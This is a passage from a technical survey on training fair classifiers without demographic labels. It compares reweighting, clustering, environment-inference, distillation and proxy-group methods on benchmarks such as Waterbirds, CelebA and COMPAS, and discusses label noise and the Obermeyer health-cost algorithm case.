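where $L_B$ is the biased network's loss and $L_D$ is the second network's own. If these losses are 2 and 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the biased network's loss is only 0.1, the weight is 0.17. The deliberate bias proved essential on the coloured digits. LfF was 74.0% accurate on the unbiased test images, but a version with an ordinary first network was only 49.9% accurate, no better than average-loss training.

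*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that looks for groups in a model's internal features instead of its list of errors. GEORGE trains an ordinary model, separates the examples by outcome class, and clusters each class by those features. It then trains a second model with the clusters as groups, using group DRO, a form of DRO that minimises the loss of the worst-off group on a given list. The reasoning is that a model must treat two subgroups alike if its features don't distinguish them, so a large accuracy gap between them implies that the features separate them to some degree.

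The clusters can be useful even when the second model is no better. On photographs of skin lesions, an ordinary model had an overall AUC of 0.957. GEORGE's clusters showed that many benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The AUC was 0.922 on images without a patch and 0.875 on the harder cases for which doctors had needed a biopsy, so a clinic that saw only the overall figure would have overestimated the model. Retraining left the two lower figures almost unchanged, at 0.912 and 0.876.

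Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) instead searches for the most damaging way to split the data in two. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, call the two parts environments, $e_1$ and $e_2$. They start from the condition that a model's output should mean the same thing in both:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h, e_2] \quad \text{for every output } h.$$

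For the lender, this means people with the same score should repay at the same rate in every environment. EIIL holds the first model fixed and finds the split that violates the condition most. It then trains a second model either to satisfy the condition across that split or to do well in the worse environment.

If 100 applicants have a score of 40% and 40 of them repaid, the worst split puts those 40 in one environment and the other 60 in the other, giving repayment rates of 100% and 0%. When the first model is very confident, this kind of split can separate its correct predictions from its mistakes. That happened when Creager and colleagues applied a simplified version of EIIL to online comments. EIIL and JTT then use the same groups and differ only in how they train the second model.

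### Benchmark results and the groups behind them

Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods on four benchmarks. Each benchmark's groups combine the outcome with another attribute, which the table lists above the worst-group accuracies. The researchers tuned every method using group labels from a validation set, and group DRO also used group labels from the training set.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
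|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Type of bird | Blond hair or not | Relation between two sentences | Toxic comment or not |
| Other attribute | Background | Sex | Negation words | Demographic groups mentioned |
| Average loss | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

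JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO. But it lowered overall accuracy, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

Of the datasets in the table, only CelebA divides people by a protected attribute, and its worst-off group is blond men. The groups based on backgrounds and negation words have nothing to do with discrimination. CivilComments is more relevant to fairness, but its groups depend on whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. On that dataset, giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight worked about as well as group DRO and needed no group labels.

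GEORGE and EIIL also improved on average-loss training in their developers' own tests. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a general-purpose image model instead, the CelebA figure rose to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% they got with true group labels. These features did worse than the original ones on the other datasets, however. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 61.6% to 67.0% on CivilComments.

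Creager and colleagues also tested EIIL on the Adult census data, with groups defined by race and sex. They altered the data so that group membership predicted income in training and the relationship reversed in the test. EIIL's test accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 61.3% for ARL and 31.1% for average-loss training. The result shows that EIIL can stop a model from using race and sex as shortcuts when their relationship to income changes. It is weaker evidence about ordinary lending, where next year's applicants usually resemble this year's.

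Newer methods have scored higher. POTER, from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), reached 90.9% on Waterbirds using group labels for the validation images only, almost the same as group DRO's earlier score with labels for the training images too. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its method, SCER, had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods it compared on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other image benchmarks. That comparison used group labels to choose the final version of every method, including those meant to work without them.

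### Soft labels from a teacher model

The methods above give more influence to the first model's mistakes. Chai, Jang and Wang, in *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation*, do almost the reverse. They train a large "teacher" network until it overfits, then use its probabilities to soften the labels for a smaller "student" network:

$$y' = \alpha\,\hat{y}^{\,t} + (1-\alpha)\,y.$$

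Here $y$ is the recorded outcome, $\hat{y}^{\,t}$ is the teacher's probability, and $\alpha$ is the teacher's weight. Suppose an applicant repaid, so $y=1$, but the teacher gave only a 60% chance of repayment. With $\alpha=0.5$, the student's target is 0.8 instead of 1. A student that wrongly predicts 30% is then 50 points from its target instead of 70, so training corrects this mistake less strongly than it ordinarily would.

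Chai and colleagues argue that the softened labels also give more weight to hard cases that the student gets right. The loss on these cases does rise, but training can then make the student less confident in the right answer. If the student predicts 90% in the example above, training now lowers the prediction towards 80%. The method may therefore work partly by discouraging confident predictions.

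All their tests used protected attributes, including race and sex on COMPAS. With ordinary labels, the equalized-odds gap between races was 38.3%. Soft labels reduced it to 20.3% and lowered accuracy only from 64.1% to 63.3%. The gap was 30.4% with DRO and 29.5% with ARL. On CelebA, where the model predicted whether people had rated a face attractive, the gap between men and women fell from 26.4% to 10.6%.

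The teacher's own gap between races on COMPAS was 39.6%, so the student's improvement did not come from a fair teacher. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) also found that a student could be fairer than its teacher, but the teacher in that study was already fairer than an ordinary student, and the paper attributes the student's improvement to knowledge passed on by the teacher. The reason distillation helps is therefore unsettled.

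*Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* divides the data by a first model's confidence instead of its mistakes. On COMPAS, with a model that did not use race, racial gaps in error rates were at most 13 points among cases with confidence below 60%, but 35 to 37 points among cases above 80%. This complicates the idea that unfairness is concentrated in cases that are hard to predict. The paper suggests that biased outcome labels may be responsible. Its method, Reckoner, starts by training one model on the confident cases and another on the uncertain ones. It then trains the second model briefly on labels from the first and transfers what the second has learned back to the first.

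### Group labels hidden in the tuning

JTT does not need group labels for training, but someone has to choose when to stop the first model and how often to repeat its mistakes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high only when the first model stopped after 40 to 60 passes. Liu and colleagues found suitable settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. They then repeated the tuning using average accuracy, which any developer can measure:

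| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by group | Waterbirds, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by group | CelebA, tuned by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without group labels, JTT offers little or no advantage over ordinary training. Sohoni and colleagues' average-loss models, also selected without group labels, scored 63.3% and 40.3% on the same two benchmarks, though their set-up differed in other ways. JTT's weak result is expected, because a repetition factor of 1 turns it into ordinary training and larger factors tend to reduce average accuracy. Tuning for average accuracy therefore favours settings that do little for the worst-off group. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) also notes a considerable gap between methods that use some group labels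 and those that use none.

A few labels may be enough to tune JTT, which still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled images, though it fell to 76.0% with half that number. A lender with a small sample of applicants who had agreed to state their race could try the same approach, but it would have to know in advance which groups to ask about.

Developers with no group labels can instead tune on worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever outcome the model predicts least well. The lender would compare accuracy among people who repaid with accuracy among people who defaulted. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found this rule "surprisingly effective". They also found that the methods improved results for some kinds of imbalance but not others, and that higher worst-group accuracy could come with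 lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

Worst-class accuracy is a weak measure of accuracy for a small group. In CelebA, men make up 6% of blond people. Liu and colleagues' average-loss model was 47.2% accurate for blond men and 89.1% for blond women, so its accuracy for all blond people was about 87%. If it had misclassified every blond man, that figure would still have been about 84%. Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy probably works on CelebA because settings that help with a rare outcome also help the small group within it. It would be less useful if the neglected group were spread evenly across outcomes.

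Another option is to build substitute groups for the validation data. GEORGE selects its model by accuracy on the worst cluster. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) groups the validation examples by their true outcome and a biased model's prediction, then averages the accuracies of the resulting groups. If the biased model is right about 5,000 people who repaid and wrong about 100, the 100 together count as much as the 5,000. This favors models that correct the biased model's mistakes, but it helps a protected group only if those mistakes affect that group.

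*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) describes Auto-D3M, which finds and removes training examples that contribute to a bias. The method uses no group labels at any stage, and the paper reports competitive worst-group accuracy. In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar retrain only the last layer of a network, using data held back from the first training. They found that this also works without group labels, but in some cases much of the gain came from balancing the outcome classes. That fits the earlier evidence that ARL's gains on Adult may have come from giving weight to a rare outcome.

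POTER has the best recent result without group labels, at 89.3% on Waterbirds, 1.6 points below its score with them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* requires the validation data to be representative of the test data. On Waterbirds, meeting this requirement indirectly uses some group information. Birds on mismatched backgrounds are much more common in the validation set than in the training set, and the benchmark's creators had to know the backgrounds to arrange that.

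Sohoni and colleagues measured how much this helps. GEORGE scored 76.2% on Waterbirds when they reweighted the validation images to match the training data, which was their default, and 83.3% when they kept the original validation mix. The second score is almost the same as the 83.8% it reached when they used true group labels to select the model. The lender's validation records would come from the same pool of applicants as its training records, so a group that was rare in one would be equally rare in the other.

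### Two explanations for the same data

Another obstacle, besides tuning, is that features and outcomes alone cannot in general reveal which features are shortcuts and which are stable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *ZIN*. They define a stable feature as a direct cause of the outcome, whose relationship to the outcome stays the same when circumstances change.

Their example has two yes-or-no features. Suppose the car lender pools 10,000 loans, half from each of two years, and the features are whether the applicant has savings and whether the applicant lives in North. A feature "matches" a loan if it points to the outcome that occurred. Having savings and living in North both point to repayment.

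| | District matches | District does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Savings match | 6,375 loans | 1,125 loans |
| Savings do not match | 2,125 loans | 375 loans |

Savings match the outcome for 75% of loans, and district matches for 85%. Two quite different explanations produce exactly these numbers:

- Savings are the stable feature and match 75% of the time in both years. District is a shortcut that matches 80% of the time in the first year and 90% in the second.
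- District is the stable feature and matches 85% of the time in both years. Savings are a shortcut that match 80% of the time in the first year and 70% in the second.

The lender should rely on savings if the first explanation is correct and on district if the second is. If it knew the year of each loan, it could see which feature's accuracy had stayed constant. Without the years, no algorithm can tell the two explanations apart, however many loans it examines. Lin and colleagues show that the same problem arises for essentially any dataset generated in this way.

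They confirmed it on two sets of coloured digits with the same proportions as the example. In one set, the digit's shape was the stable feature and colour was the shortcut, and in the other the roles were reversed. At test time, the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of cases.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 14.5% | 80.1% |
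| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant training with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeded on the first dataset and failed on the second because it assumes that the first model has learned the shortcut. Colour was the better predictor in both training sets, so EIIL trained its second model to ignore colour each time. LfF and average-loss training failed on the first dataset. Only the method that was given each example's environment did well on both.

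Creager and colleagues had already found the same weakness. They varied the share of digits with wrong labels, which changed how well shape predicted the label. With more than 20% label noise, the first model relied on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as a method with known environments. With less than 10%, the first model correctly relied on shape. Average-loss training then did well but EIIL failed, which shows that a second stage can make a good first model worse.

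A method can still succeed on a particular dataset, but the theorem means that its success depends on an assumption the data cannot confirm, such as that networks learn shortcuts before stable features. Lin and colleagues suggest adding information about where the data came from, such as a date or location, and derive conditions under which this is enough to identify the stable features. The lender has application dates, which would help if the relationship between district and repayment had changed over time while the one between savings and repayment had not. Even then, the dates would only show which features predict repayment consistently, and those features can still be closely correlated with race.

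## When the people a model gets wrong are not the protected group

Every method that gives more weight to a model's errors relies on those errors to identify the neglected group. This can fail even when the group fares much worse than everyone else. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants belong to a minority with a 40% error rate, and the other 80 belong to a majority with a 20% error rate. The model makes 8 errors in the minority and 16 in the majority, so two-thirds of the people it gets wrong are from the majority. It is also right about 12 of the 20 minority applicants, so giving more weight to its errors misses most of the minority.

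### How the overlap changes

If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population and its error rate is $r$ times everyone else's, its share of all errors is

$$\frac{\alpha r}{\alpha r + 1 - \alpha}.$$

Only the ratio of the error rates matters, so rates of 4% and 2% give the same one-third as rates of 40% and 20%. The table shows the minority's share of the errors for different group sizes and ratios.

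| Group's share of the population | Twice the error rate | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 40% | 57% | 73% | 87% |

A group that makes up 20% of people accounts for most of the errors only if its error rate is more than four times everyone else's. For a group that makes up 5%, the rate has to be more than 19 times as high.

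On two benchmarks, most errors also came from outside the worst-off group. In the hair-colour test that Liu and colleagues ran on CelebA, the ordinary model misclassified 52.8% of blond men and 10.9% of blond women. Men make up only about 6% of the blond people in the dataset, so they account for about 24% of these errors even though their error rate is almost five times as high. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues measured the worst-off group's share of the error set directly and found that it was about a fifth.

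A small overlap between the errors and the minority can still help. If the lender gives each of the 24 errors in the first example five times the weight of a correct case, the minority's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 27%. Doubling the weight of every minority member instead would raise it to 33%, but the lender would have to know who those members were. How much the extra weight helps also depends on why the model made each error.

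### Wrong labels

When a recorded outcome is wrong, a correct prediction looks like an error. To test the effect of such label noise, Lahoti and colleagues flipped the income labels of a random share of Adult's training examples. They trained ARL and DRO on the altered data, then measured AUC for women on test data with the original labels. They set DRO to protect any group of at least 20% and repeated each test ten times.

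The two methods performed almost equally while fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong. Above 20%, DRO's performance fell sharply. This is probably because a model that has learned the true pattern has a high loss on examples with reversed labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, these examples can fill half of the fifth of the data with the highest loss. At 20% they can fill all of it, so the extra weight DRO gives to that fifth can go entirely to examples with wrong labels.

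ARL also got worse as the noise increased. Its adversary cannot easily single out random mistakes, but it can give more weight to a whole outcome class, and reversing labels at random corrupts the rarer class most. In Adult's usual proportions, 77% of people are low earners. If 20% of all labels were reversed, 15.4% of the data would be low earners mislabeled as high earners, and 18.4% would be correctly labeled high earners. About 46% of the high-earner labels would then be wrong, and ARL gave this class high weights.

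Both methods performed well when Lahoti and colleagues instead changed the share of women in the training data, so they seem to handle a shortage of examples from a group better than errors in the labels.

Real datasets may already contain enough misleading examples to make DRO perform poorly. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary model on COMPAS, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated the process until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the full data, two versions of DRO were less accurate than average-loss training, both overall and for the worst-off of four groups defined by race or sex. The accuracy of both versions also jumped up and down during training. On the reduced data, both were stable and performed well. Reversing 20% of the remaining labels made them unstable again but only slightly affected average-loss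 training.

Rearrest is hard to predict, so the 1,000 examples removed in this experiment may include many people whose labels were correct but unexpected. The experiment therefore does not show that a fifth of the COMPAS labels were wrong. Some of these correctly labeled people may also belong to the groups that DRO is supposed to protect.

Label noise can also be concentrated in one group. Suppose the lender has 1,000 loan records, 100 of them from group B, and its clerks recorded 30 of group B's repaid loans as defaults, so only 3% of all labels are wrong. If the model correctly predicts that these 30 people would repay, the wrong labels give them high losses, and reweighting increases their influence. The high-loss cases then match the protected group well, but the extra weight teaches the model to reject group B applicants who would repay. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning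 under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tested noise concentrated in minority groups and found that even a method designed to handle evenly spread label noise got substantially worse.

### Hard cases unrelated to the group

Some people are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to a protected attribute. Suppose 200 of the lender's 1,000 applicants belong to group B, and 100 of the 1,000, including 20 from group B, are self-employed with irregular incomes. If the model is wrong about 40% of the self-employed applicants in each group, a reweighting method can easily find them. But group B makes up 20% of the self-employed, the same as its share of all applicants, so the extra weight does not favour it.

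In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that the "least advantaged group" in a classification task may consist mainly of misclassified examples. Improving results for these examples may do little for communities that are disadvantaged outside the data.

DRO can even harm the protected group. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the worst case for DRO is a group with a low average loss that contains a small set of people with very high losses. In the following invented example, a developer choosing between two models wants to protect any group that makes up at least 20% of the population.

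| | People | Average loss, model 1 | Average loss, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, easy cases | 60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Majority, hard cases | 20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Minority | 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Whole majority | 80 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Everyone | 100 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The minority is the worse-off group under both models, but the 20 people with the highest losses all belong to the majority. A method that minimises the average loss of the fifth of people with the highest losses selects model 2, because that average is 0.90 under model 2 and 1.00 under model 1. Average-loss training would select model 1, which is better for the minority. The worst-case guarantee still holds under model 2, since the minority's loss of 0.75 is below the bound of 0.90.

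### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Methods that give extra weight to the people a model gets wrong also upweight people with noisy labels and people who are hard to predict, who may not belong to the protected group. A biased outcome label can hide a disparity completely, because a model that predicts the label accurately makes no error when measured against it.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments for people with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems apply such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

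The algorithm used insurance claims from one year, without race as an input, to produce a risk score for the next. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate how this gap affected access to the programme, the team replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7%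 to 46.5%.

The cause was that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical spending as a proxy label for health need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

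The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction of cost "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

Reweighting errors would not have found this bias. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other $8,200 because she has less access to care. A model that predicts both costs exactly has no loss on either patient, so neither gets extra weight, but it still ranks the second patient as less needy. If the model had predicted $9,000 for her, giving her more weight would push the prediction down towards $8,200 and lower her rank further.

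The real algorithm underestimated Black patients' costs relative to white patients', by about 3% at the median and 4% in the top 5%. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' scores a little, but the difference in chronic conditions at the 97th percentile was 26%. Group labels would not have been enough either, because a hospital that knew every patient's race but checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

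Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, without race, to predict different outcomes. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of scores for each model.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
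| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients without changing the training method. It captured less of the total cost but more of the illness the programme was supposed to manage.

Doctors who saw the original scores corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those of them with the worst predicted health.

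The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Finding such a problem requires knowing what the label leaves out. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* therefore includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The same problem can arise outside health care. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which reflects how closely police watch different groups, and that hiring algorithms may predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices.

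### Why better accuracy need not equalise approvals

Even with perfect labels, a reweighting method that improves the worst-off group's accuracy may not make approval rates more equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) includes a short derivation for models that satisfy equalized odds. Let $\text{TPR}$ be the approval rate among people who would repay and $\text{FPR}$ the approval rate among people who would default, both equal across groups. If a share $p_g$ of group $g$ would repay, the group's approval rate is

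$$\text{FPR} + p_g(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

The gap between two groups is therefore

$$|p_a - p_b| \times |\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|.$$

The car lender's groups have repayment rates of 60% and 40%. If the lender approves 90% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones in each group, the groups' approval rates differ by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. A better model that approves 95% and 5% makes more accurate decisions for both groups but widens the gap to 18 points.

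*The Pokémon Theorem* also gives the minimum error for a model with equal error rates and a chosen approval gap. If the two groups are the same size, half of the lender's applicants would repay. Reducing the gap to 5 points while keeping equalized odds would mean wrong decisions about at least 37.5% of applicants. Eliminating the gap would mean wrong decisions about at least 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

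Equal accuracy does not guarantee equalized odds. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives an example of a classifier that misclassifies 15% of people in each group. In one group, all the errors are false alarms about routine cases, while in another they are all emergencies treated as routine. Because accuracy is already equal, a method that equalizes it would not need to change this result.

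### The warning against high-stakes use

Hashimoto and colleagues describe their own method as "unsuitable for high-stakes fairness applications such as classifiers for loans, criminality, or admissions". They explain that the minorities DRO finds in such problems may differ from the demographic groups known to suffer from historical and societal bias. They attribute this mismatch to the looseness of the method's bound and suggest that assuming similar people have similar losses could reduce it. Duchi and colleagues later developed a version of this idea. But Hashimoto and colleagues also regard fairness as fundamentally a question of causes, which a method based on observed losses can only partly address.

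Later researchers often tested label-free methods on these kinds of problem, including rearrest in COMPAS and bar-exam results in LSAC. Even if a method did well on these datasets, the warning would still apply to real decisions, where the outcome labels may be biased and nobody can check which groups benefited.

### Noise-aware weighting

Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues addressed this with DORO, which ignores a chosen share of the highest-loss examples in each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. DORO was more accurate and more stable than DRO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments.

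The share of data that DORO ignores must be at least the true share of outliers, which the developer does not know. A large share can exclude the people who most need protection. If the lender ignores 10% of applicants during training and a badly served group makes up 5%, it could ignore the entire group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) reports that DORO's algorithm has no formal guarantee of reaching a solution and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

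A more gradual approach lowers the weight of suspicious examples without dropping them. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability a model gives to an example's recorded label with the highest probability it gives to any label. If these are 5% and 90%, the model strongly favors a different label, and LiLAW treats the example as hard. During training, LiLAW learns how much weight to give easy, moderate and hard examples, using validation data that may also contain wrong labels.

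Moturu and colleagues tested LiLAW on ten sets of medical images with half the training labels wrong. It raised accuracy from 31.8% to 52.2% on one set and by 0.4 to 7.1 points on the others. They also report improved fairness on Adult. However, the part of the weight that identifies hard examples gave high scores to both mislabelled images and difficult images with correct labels. A lender would face the same ambiguity when an applicant given a 5% chance of repaying is recorded as having repaid. The record may be wrong, or the applicant may belong to a group whose creditworthiness the model underestimates. Moturu and colleagues caution that LiLAW does not justify autonomous decisions in high-stakes settings.

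Two other recent methods use group labels to resolve some of this ambiguity. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* introduces POTER, which builds a reference set from validation examples with known groups, giving rare groups a larger share. It then weights each training example by how closely its features resemble those of reference examples with the same label, rather than by its loss. A landbird wrongly labelled as a waterbird will usually look unlike the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. The paper reports that POTER remained robust even when the label noise was concentrated in minority groups.

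*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a small set of examples with group labels to set the weights for the rest. Reversing up to 40% of the labels in the remaining data only slightly reduced worst-group accuracy, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. In both studies, the examples with group labels also had correct outcome labels, but the car lender has no such examples for race.

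None of these methods would detect a proxy label such as medical cost. They flag labels that conflict with the model or with trusted examples, but low spending by Black patients is a regular pattern that a cost model learns to predict.

### Limits on the shape of a region

ARL and SURE instead restrict the regions that can receive extra weight, which helps keep out scattered data-entry errors. But self-employed applicants are easy to describe, so these restrictions do not exclude them.

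The restrictions can also exclude the protected group. In the earlier example, district and bank revealed a person's group only in combination. If the model's errors were concentrated in group B, neither feature on its own would show an unusual error rate. SURE begins its search with single features, so it would find nothing. A linear adversary could not represent the combination either, although it might find part of the group if the members' outcomes were unusual. A more flexible adversary could find the whole group, but it could also fit more of the noise.

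### Protecting whoever is badly served

Another reply is that a badly served group deserves protection whether or not it matches a legal category. Refusing a loan to self-employed people who would repay it also harms them. Hashimoto and colleagues base their goal on Rawls's argument that maximising the welfare of the worst-off group is fair, and stable because minorities then have reason to support the arrangement. They apply this argument to predictive accuracy, which they treat as a resource to distribute.

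Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach inherits the objections to Rawls. J. Altham objected in 1973 that Rawls focuses on an abstract worst-off group instead of demographic groups or individuals. Others object to extreme aversion to risk, or prefer to maximise total welfare while giving less weight to gains for well-off people. Hashimoto and colleagues do not try to settle this debate.

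The reply is most convincing when the high-loss people share a problem the developer can fix, as speakers with the same accent do. It is weaker when they share only bad luck, because different people will be unlucky next year. It also does not answer a complaint of racial discrimination. A lender that improved its predictions for self-employed applicants could truthfully claim to serve them better, but it would have no evidence that it had treated Black applicants more fairly.

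## Using correlated features as substitute groups

A developer who wants to help a particular protected group, rather than whoever the model serves badly, can choose an observed feature correlated with that group and enforce fairness across the feature's values. For example, the car lender could treat its two districts, North and South, as proxy groups for A and B and require equal approval rates in both. Any method that normally needs group labels can use proxy groups instead.

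How much this helps depends on how the disparity arose. The lender in the earlier example approved 60% of applicants in North and 30% in South, regardless of group, so it could remove the whole 18-point gap between groups by approving 45% in both districts.

The other lender favoured group A directly, approving 54% of its members and 36% of group B's in each district. It could bring both districts to 45% by lowering everyone's approval rate by 5.4 points in North and raising it by 5.4 points in South. Group A makes up 80% of North and 20% of South, so its overall rate would fall only to 50.8% and group B's would rise only to 39.2%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 18 points to 11.5.

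### Photo counts, race and sex as substitutes

Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) tested the approach in *Proxy Fairness*, using the Adult data and four datasets from a large internet company. They gave each proxy group its own cut-off, as Hardt and colleagues' method does with true groups, by adding a number to its members' scores:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = f(x) + \sum_k \beta_k\, \tilde{g}_k(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original score, $\tilde{g}_k(x)$ is 1 for members of proxy group $k$ and 0 for everyone else, and $\beta_k$ is the adjustment for that group.

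Their main goal was accurate coverage, meaning that the share of a group the model labels positive equals the share that really is positive. The table shows the coverage error on test data, which is the average difference between these shares across the true groups, in percentage points.

| True groups | Proxy groups | No adjustment | Adjusting proxy groups | Adjusting true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
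| Business size | Number of photos | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| 500 providers | 100 buckets by provider size | 16.11 | 13.94 | 6.31 |
| Sex (Adult) | Race | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| Race (Adult) | Sex | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 16 world regions | Chain business or not | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |

In the first row, the model decided whether to recommend a local business. Gupta and colleagues sorted businesses into three equal sets by how many photos users had submitted. Adjusting these sets reduced the coverage error by more than a quarter, while accuracy fell slightly, from 56.51% to 56.43%. When they tuned the same three adjustments for accuracy instead, the coverage error was 9.17, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain.

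Finer proxy groups worked better in the second row, where the model chose results from providers of very different sizes. Using two buckets reduced the error to 15.90, while using 100 reduced it to 13.94 but also lowered accuracy from 66.78% to 65.90%.

The Adult results surprised Gupta and colleagues, because race and sex seem poor substitutes for each other. One possible explanation is that accurate coverage within any set of groups also makes coverage accurate overall. Suppose the share of people a model labels as high earners is 4 points too low for men and 2 points too low for women. Raising the share by 3 points for everyone would reduce both errors to 1 point without using any information about sex. The experiments did not include a uniform adjustment for the whole population, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the proxy groups.

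Equal opportunity compares each group with the overall rate, so this kind of general correction does not help in the same way. When Gupta and colleagues used equal opportunity as the goal on Adult, adjusting by race reduced the average error for the sexes only from 6.04 to 5.58, or to 5.40 when they tuned the race adjustments for accuracy. Adjusting by sex itself reduced it to 0.43. They suspect equal opportunity is more fragile because it depends on how outcomes are distributed within the protected groups.

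Small groups caused a different problem, overfitting, in the fourth company dataset, where Gupta and colleagues used 35 regions as proxies for 24 languages. The adjustments nearly eliminated the error across languages in the training data but raised it from 24.02 to 25.25 in the test data. Using the true languages instead of regions did no better, at 25.31. Limiting the adjustments to the ten largest regions avoided most of the overfitting but reduced the error only to 23.83, because most of the error was in the smaller languages.

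### When a proxy constraint moves a model the wrong way

Gupta and colleagues explain these mixed results geometrically. They treat each possible model as a point whose coordinates are its parameters. Ordinary training finds the most accurate model, $\theta^*$. The models that are fair to the true groups form one region, and those that are fair to the proxy groups form another. Adding a proxy constraint moves the solution from $\theta^*$ to the most accurate model in the proxy region.

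This move has a proven but limited guarantee. It holds when the two regions overlap, each is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), and accuracy falls equally fast in every direction from $\theta^*$. The most accurate point in the proxy region is then the one nearest $\theta^*$, and moving there never takes the model further from the overlap.

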